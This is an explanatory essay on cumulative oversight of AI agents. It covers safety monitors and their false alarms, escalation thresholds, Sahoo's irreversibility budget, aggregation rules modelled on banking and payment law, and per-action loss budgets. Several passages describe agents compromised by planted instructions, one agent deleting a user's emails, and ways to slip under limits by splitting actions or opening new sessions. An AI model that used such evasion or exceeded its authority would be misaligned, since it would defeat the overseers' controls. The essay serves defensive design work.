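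A fairer test would use one type of task in which some agents leak data and others do not, with labels from people who have read the emails. The monitor would then have to tell the runs apart by what the agents did.

### Later monitors and longer runs

DreamGuard, the monitor that Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, was also trained on SafetyDrift's runs. It uses a small neural network, rather than fixed risk levels, to update a summary of the run at each step and estimate the danger of the next action. Two people checked the labels for each step. Lin and colleagues report that, on runs not used to train it, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones with 3.7% false alarms. Their main comparison leaves out SafetyDrift's monitor, so it cannot show which of the two is better.

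With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, a test with planted instructions, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs, and its false alarm rate rose to 29.4%. A company that planned around the first result could have staff handling about eight times as many false alarms as it expected. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitor with data from the setting where it will be used.

Long runs create another difficulty for monitors that add up small signs of danger. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The method finds a direction associated with danger by subtracting the average change in activations during harmless steps from the average change during harmful ones. The monitor then adds up how far each step moves the activations along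 that direction.

Harmless steps also move the model a little in that direction, and over a long run their combined effect can outweigh that of a single harmful step. Subtracting the average harmless movement does not fully solve this, because individual steps still vary around the average. Suppose the remaining movements are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful step adds 5. After four steps, an alarm set at 5 would go off in 0.6% of harmless runs. After 100 steps, the total random movement has a standard deviation of 10, and the same alarm would go off in 31% of harmless runs. Raising the threshold to 23 would reduce false alarms to about 1%, but the alarm would catch fewer than 4% of runs with one harmful step.

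## Why a growing total should bring stricter oversight, and when it should not

The case for tightening oversight as an agent's total grows rests on four premises:

1. Checks on single actions do not limit the total.
2. The total matters to whoever bears the loss.
3. Someone can estimate the total in time to act on it.
4. At that point, stricter oversight prevents more harm than it costs.

If all four premises hold, the retailer should watch its refund agent more closely after $30,000 of refunds than after $300. It could lower the approval threshold, pause the agent until a person has reviewed its work, or remove some of its tools. The fourth premise is the hardest to defend.

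### Why past actions may be irrelevant

Suppose 3% of refund claims are false, losses add, and the retailer cares only about its average loss. The retailer then loses an average of $2.70 on the first $90 refund of the day, and the same on the 400th. If paying an employee $5 to check a claim isn't worth it in the morning, it isn't worth it in the evening either, because the money already paid out is gone whatever the agent does next.

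DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a formal version of this point. In their model, an agent either acts on its own decision or refers it to a person. A referral costs c in labour, a wrong action costs w, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p)w on average. The agent should refer the decision when this is more than c, which means when:

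p < 1 − c/w

If a check costs $5 and a refund is $90, the agent should refer any refund it is less than 94.4% sure about. The formula does not include the number of earlier actions, so an agent that follows it is equally strict all day.

Investors face a similar question with stop-loss rules, which move money out of an investment once its losses over some period pass a limit. *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) shows that if each return is independent of the last, such a rule always lowers the average return, because the investment still pays better on average than the safe alternative. But if losses tend to follow losses, the rule can raise the average return. It can also make returns less volatile, which matters to an investor who could not survive a large loss.

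Anyone who wants stricter oversight after many actions therefore has to show that the earlier actions change something about the next decision, such as how likely harm is, how much it would matter, or how much time or effort a review takes.

### When earlier actions change the next decision

A loss of the same size does more harm if it pushes the total past the point where losses become ruinous. The retailer with $50,000 in the bank and $20,000 of wages due that evening can still pay its staff in full after 333 refunds of $90. The 334th refund is no larger than the first, but it does far more damage because it leaves too little to cover the wages.

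A real case is Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose conventional software, not an AI agent, placed millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the firm lost more than $460 million (about $10 million a minute) and nearly went bankrupt.

The second premise is weaker for an organisation with more money. A retailer with $50 million in the bank can treat a $36,000 day as routine, and an insurer that covers thousands of retailers can be nearly indifferent to any one of them. But even insurers worry about many losses at once. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but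 not a thousand simultaneous losses from a shared model or supplier. A report he co-wrote, described in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, gives a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, though this is not a forecast.

Shared causes of failure matter because they make a ruinous total loss more likely, and because one failure then suggests that others are under way. They don't change the average loss, so they give no reason for stricter oversight if whoever bears the loss is indifferent to risk. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) examined recorded runs from AgentDojo in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that met a given instruction took the same kind of outside action.

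Earlier actions can make the next one more dangerous. For example, sending an outside email is riskier once the agent has read confidential records. *SciTrace* (2026) offers some evidence from agents that do scientific research. It looked at runs in which a monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. A check on the whole run caught 78.8% of them. In one, the agent queried a database of pathogen genomes, searched for regions linked to antibiotic resistance, and asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. The whole-run check blocked the third request because it detected a dangerous pattern, so the result supports considering an agent's history but not limiting a running total.

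A review can also cost less per action when one person checks many actions together. Suppose an employee's time costs $10 for opening the refund system and reading the policy, plus 20 cents for each refund checked. Checking one refund costs $10.20 and guards against an average loss of $2.70. Checking 100 costs $30 and guards against an average loss of $270, so the review saves money if it prevents or recovers more than a ninth of that loss. The employee may also notice that 60 claims have the same wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review as one form of oversight for long tasks, where it considers approving every action impossible.

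Batch review prevents a loss only if the retailer holds the payments until the review or can get the money back. The case for batch review supports reviewing at regular intervals, but not tightening oversight between reviews.

### A high total as a warning sign

A high total can be evidence that something is wrong with the agent. Suppose that 1% of runs are compromised, for instance by planted instructions, and that 80% of compromised runs reach 300 refunds in a day. Only 5% of normal runs do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run with 300 refunds is compromised:

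(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.008 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 14%

Out of 10,000 runs, 80 compromised ones and 495 normal ones would reach 300 refunds, so an alarm at that level would be false about six times in seven. It could still be worth answering. Suppose a review costs $50 and stopping a compromised run saves $1,000. Reviewing a random run would save $10 on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing one that has reached 300 refunds would save about $139 on average.

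This is consistent with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula. The retailer compares a probability with a threshold that stays the same all day, and the agent's record changes that probability. The probability is also hard to know without looking at results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

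The 14% probability of compromise depends heavily on how often normal runs reach 300 refunds. If 20% of them do so during a sale, the probability falls to about 4% and the review is no longer worthwhile. If normal and compromised runs reach that level equally often, the total does not help distinguish them.

A quick check may be enough to clear the agent. Suppose half the refunds in a compromised run are false, compared with 3% in a normal one. If an employee checks five refunds at random and all are genuine, the probability that the run is compromised falls from 14% to about 0.6%. The retailer can then let the agent continue, and should stop treating those 300 refunds as suspicious.

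Some evidence from real agents suggests that earlier errors predict later ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical models that used the timing of earlier errors with models that did not. On 78 coding-agent sessions containing 52 errors, the models that used this history better predicted when errors occurred. Benchmark runs gave a similar result. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, partly because the error labels are provisional.

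They also built a simulation in which one error can trigger others and human checking weakens that effect. A program then learned when a person should take over from the agent:

| Change in the simulation, with the agent in control at the start | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| Errors trigger others half as strongly as in the base case | 0.9% |
| Base case | 46.4% |
| Errors trigger others 1.5 times as strongly | 73.6% |
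| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

So the right amount of oversight can depend heavily on the cost of a reviewer's time, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. However, the benefit of checking is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding.

Yan and colleagues' evidence is about errors, not volume, so an agent that has made 400 refunds without a known error has given no such warning. Those refunds show very little about the agent's reliability unless someone has checked them. If they were checked and found genuine, they are a reason to trust the agent more, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability.

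### Whether single checks limit the total, and whether anyone knows it in time

The first premise needs qualifying, because a limit of $100 per refund and a maximum of 50 refunds a day together hold the total to $5,000 a day. But the daily maximum is already a rule about the total, and it may not be enough when a company has many agents.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company that had 50 purchasing agents and was willing to risk $250,000 a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could buy. A price alert led many agents to buy at once. Every order passed its own checks, but the company's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 simulated runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With ten agents, the same checks were enough. The researchers chose the size of the orders and the surge, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often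 it does.

A safeguard that limits the share of harmful actions has a similar gap. If an agent leaks a customer's file in one of 20 actions, the share is only 5%, but the file has still been leaked. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that this share can be arbitrarily low while many runs still do harm. The paper also tests a safeguard of this kind on AgentDojo runs from two small models. The safeguard kept the share below its target at every setting, but at three of the four settings, as many runs contained a harmful event as with no safeguard (13.3% with one model and 22.5% with the other). Part of this failure may instead be due to the safeguard having access only to the current action.

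The third premise is easy to satisfy for payments, because the software has the amount before it releases the money. It is harder to satisfy when the damage appears later. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once observed losses reach the company's limit. The final exposure was 1.03 times the limit when losses were reported instantly, and 2.2 times when the reports were delayed by as long as the surge lasted. When actions are irreversible, an estimate made before each action is therefore much more useful than a prompt report of losses.

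An estimate also has to be connected to a control that can stop the system. Knight Capital had set firm-wide capital limits, but according to the SEC, the US market regulator, its controls could not block orders that exceeded them. Internal emails about an error had gone out before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the firm's software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers.

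### Busy agents, harmless exposure and evasion

A limit on the total tends to stop the busiest agents, which may also be the most useful. In the week after Christmas, 400 legitimate refunds in a day could be normal. If the limit is meant to catch misbehaviour, the retailer should compare the agent with others doing similar work. *RATION* (2026) does this by setting limits from past runs of the same type of task. A limit meant to prevent ruin should apply even when the agent behaves well, because correct refunds also use up money the retailer needs for wages.

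The lost work can be substantial. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler gave the simulated company a combined limit equal to the exposure it would accept, all routine orders before the surge went through, but only 14% of routine orders during the surge did. The surge also used up the allowance, so later routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the limit let more orders through, but in up to a third of runs, exposure then exceeded what the company would accept.

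Another complaint is that a limit on exposure may stop an agent when it has done almost no harm. The refund agent's $36,000 of exposure, for example, goes with an average loss of only $1,080. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a reserve and, for each action, deducts a cautious estimate of the possible loss, so the reserve can run out before real losses would require it. Better estimates of what the company could not recover would reduce unnecessary stops. Waiting for confirmed losses would eliminate them, but the circuit breaker did that and reacted too late.

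A limit also gives people a reason to spread work over several accounts, sessions or days. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that, under its charging rule, splitting an action into smaller ones within one account does not reduce the total charge. The proof does not cover an operator who opens new sessions or relabels the actions. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which $1,000 of refunds, divided among ten sub-accounts, incurs no charge unless the contract adds the sub-accounts together.

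Evasion weakens a limit but doesn't necessarily make it useless. A fraudster who knows that the alarm sounds at 300 refunds can stop at 299 and keep $26,910, but without the alarm, the fraudster could continue all day.

Stricter oversight can backfire if it gives people too much to review. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), referring every action to a reviewer let a larger number of dangerous actions through than referring about two-thirds of all actions, because the simulated reviewer grew tired.

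### Sahoo's irreversibility budget

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a cumulative limit for military AI agents, such as surveillance drones. The concern is that minor tool calls, each properly authorised, can together commit a force to something it cannot undo.

Each tool call has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. A database query scores 0, and sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person re-authorises it. The agent must also present its planned tool calls and their scores, so that the commander can step in earlier.

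A group of drones also has a combined budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have 5 points each, or 40 in all, but the group's budget is only 25. The group therefore reaches its limit when the drones have used an average of about 3.1 points each.

Oversight also tightens before the budget runs out. The share of the budget that remains is one of six measures of human control, and the lowest of the six determines how much the agent may do. If the other five stay high, the rules work out as follows for a drone with 5 points:

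| Points used | Budget left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Over 80% | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 2 | 60–80% | More frequent checkpoints and test commands |
| 2 to 3 | 40–60% | Reversible actions only |
| 3 to 4 | 20–40% | A person must authorise each action |
| Over 4 | Under 20% | Predefined safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

These rules do not fit well with the pause at 5 points. A drone limited to reversible actions uses very little of its budget, so it would rarely get much beyond 2 points, let alone reach 5.

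Sahoo illustrates the system with an imaginary mission, not an experiment. After 33 minutes, 71% of the budget is left. After 45 minutes, the lowest of the six measures is 0.86, which requires at least 86% of the budget to be left. The running total of budget used cannot fall by itself, so the commander must have added points to the budget, but Sahoo does not mention this. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that operators might have too much to do. An enemy could also feed the system false data to force the drones into a restricted mode.

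Sahoo argues that the underlying problems also arise outside the military, and the basic mechanism applies to companies too. If trashing an email had scored 0.05 points and the budget had been 1 point, OpenClaw would have had to pause after trashing 20 of Yue's emails, provided that software outside the model kept the count.

Other parts apply less well to a refund agent. A mission has an end and a commander on duty, but the agent may run all year, so the retailer has to decide when to reset the total and who can renew the budget overnight.

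The score is also a poor measure of damage. Nobody can unsend a thank-you email, but it does no harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that an action may do serious harm even if someone can compensate for it later. Sahoo's scoring considers how many people or things an action affects, but no action can score more than 1, so releasing a weapon counts for no more than any other action with the top score. A company would still need separate limits for its most dangerous actions.

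Sahoo's sum, like other sums of scores, also misses harmful combinations of actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider this kind of sum suitable where actions are few and people supervise closely, but not for large groups of agents that may split or mislabel their actions and respond to the same events. A law firm whose agent files a few documents a day is close to the first situation, while a retailer with hundreds of agents paying refunds is much closer to the second.

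## Aggregation rules: what is counted, over what period and for whom

Every limit on a total needs an aggregation rule, which treats several actions as one when deciding whether an agent has reached the limit. Whoever writes the rule makes four choices:

- the quantity to add up, such as dollars or the number of actions
- the window, which is the period over which actions count together
- the principal, meaning the agent, workflow, person or organisation whose total an action goes towards
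- which actions count as related

A limit such as "$10,000 of refunds a day" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the day ends at midnight or whether a second copy of the agent gets its own $10,000.

### Quantity, principal and related actions

Suppose the refund agent has a limit of $10,000 a day, and a fraudster finds a way to get false refunds of $5. The agent could pay 2,000 of them before reaching the limit. A second limit, of 150 refunds a day, would cap the loss at $750. The second limit would not be enough alone, because 150 refunds of $90 come to $13,500.

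The rule must also specify whether opposite amounts cancel out. If the agent pays $90 by mistake and recovers the money, a gross total stays at $90 and a net total returns to zero. The net total is closer to what the retailer has lost, but an agent that kept making and reversing payments would never reach the limit.

The choice of principal determines which problems a total can reveal. A total for each customer would expose someone who claims 20 refunds in a day, but not a fraudster who spreads claims across 400 names. A total for the agent would include all of those claims, but it would miss the same fraud spread over 50 agents. The retailer can count each refund toward separate totals for the customer, the agent and the company, provided its software can trace every action to the right principals.

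The choice of which actions to count together matters most when someone splits one action into several. If the retailer owes a customer $250, the agent could pay $90, $90 and $70 and stay under the $100 approval threshold each time. A rule that treats all payments for one order as a single payment would compare $250 with the threshold and send the case to an employee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) similarly requires US businesses that take large cash payments to count instalments for one purchase, or for related purchases, together.

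Without an aggregation rule, people can stay under a threshold by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. Until July 2026, the European Union charged no import duty on consignments worth up to €150, so an importer could avoid duty on €600 of goods by splitting them into four consignments of €150. According to PwC's *Elimination of the €150 duty-free allowance from 1 July 2026*, the EU abolished the exemption to prevent abuses such as this. Goods in postal consignments, for example, now incur a flat duty of €3 per category.

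### Fixed and rolling windows

Suppose an agent may spend up to $1,000 a day, and its total resets at midnight. If it spends $1,000 at 11:58 pm and another $1,000 at 12:02 am, it has spent $2,000 in four minutes without exceeding the limit on either day.

A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Before each payment, the software adds the new amount to everything the agent has paid in the previous 24 hours and releases the payment only if the total is within $1,000. The second payment would have to wait until 11:58 pm the next day. The software has to store the time and amount of every recent payment, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total.

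A rolling daily limit of $1,000 still allows $30,000 in 30 days. To restrict this accumulation, the company needs a second limit over a longer window, such as $5,000 in any 30 days. The agent could then spend $1,000 a day for five days, but it would have to wait until day 31 to spend more.

| Rule | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days | Most in any 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day, reset at midnight | $2,000 | $31,000 | $366,000 |
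| $1,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000 | $30,000 | $365,000 |
| $1,000 in any 24 hours and $5,000 in any 30 days | $1,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |

The fixed window's figures are higher because 24 hours can include parts of two calendar days, and 30 days can include parts of 31.

The short window limits how much the agent can lose before anyone notices, and the long one catches an agent that spends $900 every day without reaching the daily limit. Even the strictest rule in the table lets the total grow by about $5,000 a month for as long as the agent runs. A company that wants to cap the total permanently needs a limit that never resets, or one that only a person can renew.

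### US reports of cash transactions

US banks and other financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The Treasury set this limit in 1972 and added an aggregation rule in 1987, because customers were splitting large sums to avoid a report, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. Under the current text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the four choices are as follows:

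| Choice | US rule for banks |
|---|---|
| Quantity | More than $10,000 of cash paid in, or more than $10,000 paid out |
| Window | One business day; deposits at night, at weekends or on holidays count towards the next one |
| Principal | The person who makes the transaction, or the person on whose behalf someone makes it |
| Related actions | All of that person's cash transactions at any US branch, if the bank knows about them |

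A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day triggers a report. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so depositing $6,000 and withdrawing $5,000 does not trigger one.

The window is fixed, so a customer can deposit $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday without triggering this report, as FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* confirms. Depositing $9,000 at each of three banks on one day doesn't trigger it either, because no bank counts deposits made at the others.

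US law deals with both gaps by making deliberate splitting, known as structuring, a crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The offence has no time window, and according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), it can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days.

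The offence depends on the customer's purpose, which a bank cannot observe directly. A shop that takes about $9,900 a day and deposits it every evening leaves the same records as a money launderer. In the 2025 guidance, FinCEN therefore confirms that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must file one if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rule.

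#### What a known limit does to behaviour

GAO found that financial institutions listed more than 900,000 structuring activities in their suspicious activity reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These activities are suspected rather than proven offences, and the count excludes any splitting that no bank noticed. Some of the people involved may not have been hiding illegal money, since many bank representatives told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details sometimes split a large transaction.

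Avoiding the limit can also expose people. Many investigators told GAO that the $10,000 rule pushes criminals into behaviour that other methods can detect, such as structuring. A retailer could likewise look for customers whose refunds cluster just below $100.

#### How many reports follow

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 21.5 million currency reports that year, compared with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimate that a currency report costs about $3.40 to file, but some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81. At the 2025 volume, filing would cost about $73 million a year at $3.40 a report and $215 million at $10.

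By the end of fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million such reports that institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. That figure leaves out agencies that search copies in their own systems. An estimated 91% of agencies still told GAO that the reports were important to their work. Both findings can be true because investigators use the reports mainly as a database for looking up people they already suspect.

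According to the Year in Review, the main subject was linked to a currency report in 67% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025. Only about 1% of investigations began with such a report. About 10% began with a suspicious activity report, although institutions file far fewer of those. A total over $10,000 is therefore more useful as a record than as an alarm. A company could similarly record its agents' totals in a searchable log when they pass a low limit, and interrupt an employee only when they pass a higher one.

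GAO calculated that raising the limit from $10,000 to $20,000 would have reduced the number of reports in fiscal year 2023 by 65%. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was working on higher limits that would depend on how long a bank has known the customer. The $10,000 limit was still in force then.

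Certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico already have a lower limit and must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). An earlier order for businesses near the border set the figure at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*.

#### The work of adding up

A bank that receives a $3,000 deposit cannot know whether the same person will deposit $8,000 at another branch that afternoon, so it may have to record who made the first deposit before it has any reason to report it. Among the banks that GAO interviewed, some record the person's details for every cash transaction, one large bank does so starting at $500, and three large banks do so only above $10,000. An agent's ledger also has to include small actions when they happen, because an unrecorded action cannot count toward a later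 total.

Aggregating too broadly also causes problems. One large bank described currency reports that listed more than 750 parties. Investigators told GAO that such reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.

### European limits on small payments

In Europe, a similar rule determines when to interrupt a customer. Payment providers must normally use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of the following: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something the customer has, such as a card; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this check for small payments, within limits:

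| | Contactless payments in shops (article 11) | Remote payments, such as online purchases (article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total of earlier payments since the last check | €150 | €100 |
| *or* number of payments since the last check | five | five earlier payments |

The word "or" matters, because it means that a provider can limit either the total or the number and does not have to limit both. The two choices work quite differently in practice. If every contactless payment is the same size, a customer can make the following payments between checks:

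| Size of each payment | If the provider limits the total | If the provider limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | 76 payments (€152) | 5 payments (€10) |
| €10 | 16 payments (€160) | 5 payments (€50) |
| €50 | 4 payments (€200) | 5 payments (€250) |

The amounts in the middle column exceed €150 because the limit applies only to earlier payments, so the payment that takes the total past €150 still goes through.

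A limit on the number of payments makes someone who buys €2 coffees enter a PIN after every five, when only €10 is at stake. A limit on the total spent could let a thief make 76 small purchases before the first check. A provider that applied both limits would allow no more than five payments and no more than €200 before a check, but would interrupt customers more often.

The case for limiting both the total value and the number of actions is stronger for agents. A limit on total value controls the size of the loss, and a limit on the number catches unusual activity in small amounts, such as the 2,000 refunds of $5. Counting also works when an action has no price or the agent has recorded the wrong one.

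#### A total that resets after a check

Both European limits run from the last authentication rather than over a calendar period, so a thief with a stolen card gains nothing by waiting until the next day. A successful check resets the total because it is evidence that the real customer is still making the payments. The rule limits the loss between checks but not monthly spending, since a customer who keeps passing the checks can keep paying.

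A company should be careful about copying this reset. If an employee approves one $150 refund, that approval is no evidence about the 80 smaller refunds before it, so it should not return the agent's total to zero. An employee who has examined a sample of those 80 refunds has a better reason to reset the total.

The regulation also allows one check to cover a batch of remote payments. The authentication code must match the batch's total amount and the specified payees, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Likewise, an employee could approve 40 refunds to 40 named customers, totaling $3,600, and the software would need a new approval for a 41st.

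Payments sometimes need fewer checks because they are connected. When a customer sets up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, the provider has to authenticate only the first. The regulation sets no cumulative limit on the rest, presumably because the customer has already agreed to the whole series.

The limits for small payments have not changed since 2018, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* advises firms to expect the new regime by late 2027. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text clarifies the exemption for low-value payments and tasks the European Banking Authority with updating the technical standards, so the amounts could change.

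### Where the comparison with agents fails

Both rules depend on money having a single unit, but emails and deleted files have no unit in common. The company can set a separate limit for each kind of action, such as 50 emails and 20 deletions, but the agent could then come close to every limit at once without reaching any. The company can instead convert everything into points or dollars, but the total then depends on someone's judgement of how many emails are as serious as one deletion.

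The rules also depend on knowing who the customer is. Banks verify identities, which makes it hard for one person to register as 50 customers. But a company can start 50 copies of an agent in seconds, and each copy's total starts at zero unless the copies share one. A single agent may also serve hundreds of customers from one account.

The ban on structuring is the hardest part to transfer to AI agents, because it relies on purpose and the threat of prison. An agent might split a $250 refund only because three small payments complete the task and one large payment does not. The company can punish an employee who tells an agent to split payments, but it cannot deter the software. The company therefore needs a rule that works whatever the reason for the split, such as adding up all payments for the same order.

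A company can track its agents' payments more easily than a bank can track a customer's deposits, because the company can send every payment through one system and record it, while a bank cannot see deposits at its competitors. The company then has to use those records. Under the casino version of the US cash rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino counts as knowing about a set of transactions if any employee learns of them in the course of work, for example by examining its logs.

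## Budgets that charge each action before it is carried out

The US cash rule and the European payment limits add up face values, but agent actions with the same face value can put very different amounts at risk. Suppose a purchasing agent places a $50,000 order that the supplier will cancel for free, then signs a $50,000 contract with no exit clause. A limit on face value has to treat the two alike, even though the company risks almost nothing on the order and may lose the whole sum on the contract.

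Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead propose charging each action for its residual loss, the loss that remains after the company has cancelled, recovered or undone whatever it can. Before the agent acts, software deducts the charge from a budget, or refuses the action if too little is left. They call this an irreversibility budget, and it can be in dollars. Sahoo had already used the same name for a budget of points.

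### The charge for one action

The company cannot know in advance how much of an order it will get back, so the charge is a cautious estimate. For each type of action, a pricing service estimates how likely each possible residual loss is, then charges the amount that the loss should not exceed in, say, 95% of cases. In finance, this amount is called the action's value-at-risk at 95% confidence.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea on their simulated company, which has 50 purchasing agents and tolerates a loss of $250,000 a day. After recoveries, the company loses 25% of an order's value on average, and no more than 52% in 95% of cases. The charge is therefore 52% of the order's face value, or $26,000 for a $50,000 order.

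If the budget is also $250,000, nine such orders use $234,000 of it and leave $16,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software refuses it. A $30,000 order would still fit, because its charge is $15,600. The nine orders have a face value of $450,000, and the company loses $112,500 on them on average. The remaining $121,500 of the $234,000 charged is a cushion in case the company recovers less than usual.

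A registry identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, not from the agent's description, so a compromised agent cannot lower the charge by calling a final transfer refundable. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, it applies the highest charge that might fit. Staff can later check the charges against receipts, which show how much the company recovered.

Separate charges for each type of action also allow agents to do more work. In a simulated mix of refundable and final purchases, agents could carry out 1.8 times as much business as under a cap on face value. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

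### Reserve, then confirm or cancel

Each charge goes into three ledgers: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to and one for the whole organisation. Suppose the agent's budget is $60,000, the workflow's $150,000 and the organisation's $250,000. Two $50,000 orders together add $52,000 to each ledger. A third would take the agent to $78,000, so the software refuses it even if the other two budgets have room.

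The software handles each charge in two steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the agent acts, the software checks all three ledgers. If the charge fits in every one, it sets the amount aside in all of them. Otherwise it refuses the action.
2. **Confirm or cancel.** If the order goes through, the reservation becomes a charge. If the order fails, or the company successfully reverses it, the amount returns to the budget.

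The software has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents that check a $30,000 balance at the same moment will both see enough for a $26,000 charge. *Token Budgets* (2026) demonstrates the problem with three agents that shared a spending cap of 60 units. In all 30 runs, all three checked the balance before any had spent anything, then each spent 23, for a total of 69. When the software locked the balance during each check and reserved the money immediately, the agents stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

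*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this method to a 1986 paper by O'Neil on database transactions. A lock protects only the budget it applies to. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) prove that indivisible reservations preserve a shared limit, but they point out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two things. The company-wide ledger is meant to detect this.

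If an agent reserves $26,000 and then crashes, the money could stay locked forever, so *Pollard* (2026) gives each reservation an expiry time. But the crashed agent's order may still go through after its reservation has expired and another agent has used the money. *Pollard* therefore guarantees the limit only for actions that finish before their reservations expire. *Agent libOS* (2026), which budgets computing resources, charges the full reserved amount if it cannot tell how much an operation used. For purchases, this would mean treating an order as placed until the supplier confirmed that it was not.

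The bookkeeping is fast. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured a median of 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge in three ledgers. But their test kept the ledgers only in one computer's memory. A real company would also need to save them to disk and coordinate with other computers, which would add time.

### Results when the charges are right

The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. At each step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. After a price alert, the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. On average, this produces about 24 routine orders and 125 orders during the surge. The median order value is about $15,000.

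Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran this day 300 times with per-action limits alone and 300 times with the budget. They also varied the number of agents while keeping the company's tolerance at $250,000:

| Number of agents | Average loss with per-action limits | Average loss with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | about 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | about 0.48 times |
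| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

With per-action limits, the loss grows with the number of agents because each agent has its own allowance. With the budget, the loss stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs with 50 agents. Because of the charge, a full budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders. The company loses 25% of that on average, or $120,000, which is 0.48 of the budget.

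These results come from a simulation with constructed prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose how much the company would lose on its orders, then set the charge at exactly the 95th percentile of those losses. A real company would have to estimate that percentile, perhaps from a few dozen past orders. The simulation therefore shows that the accounting works if the charges are right, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes the budget look safer than it may be in practice.

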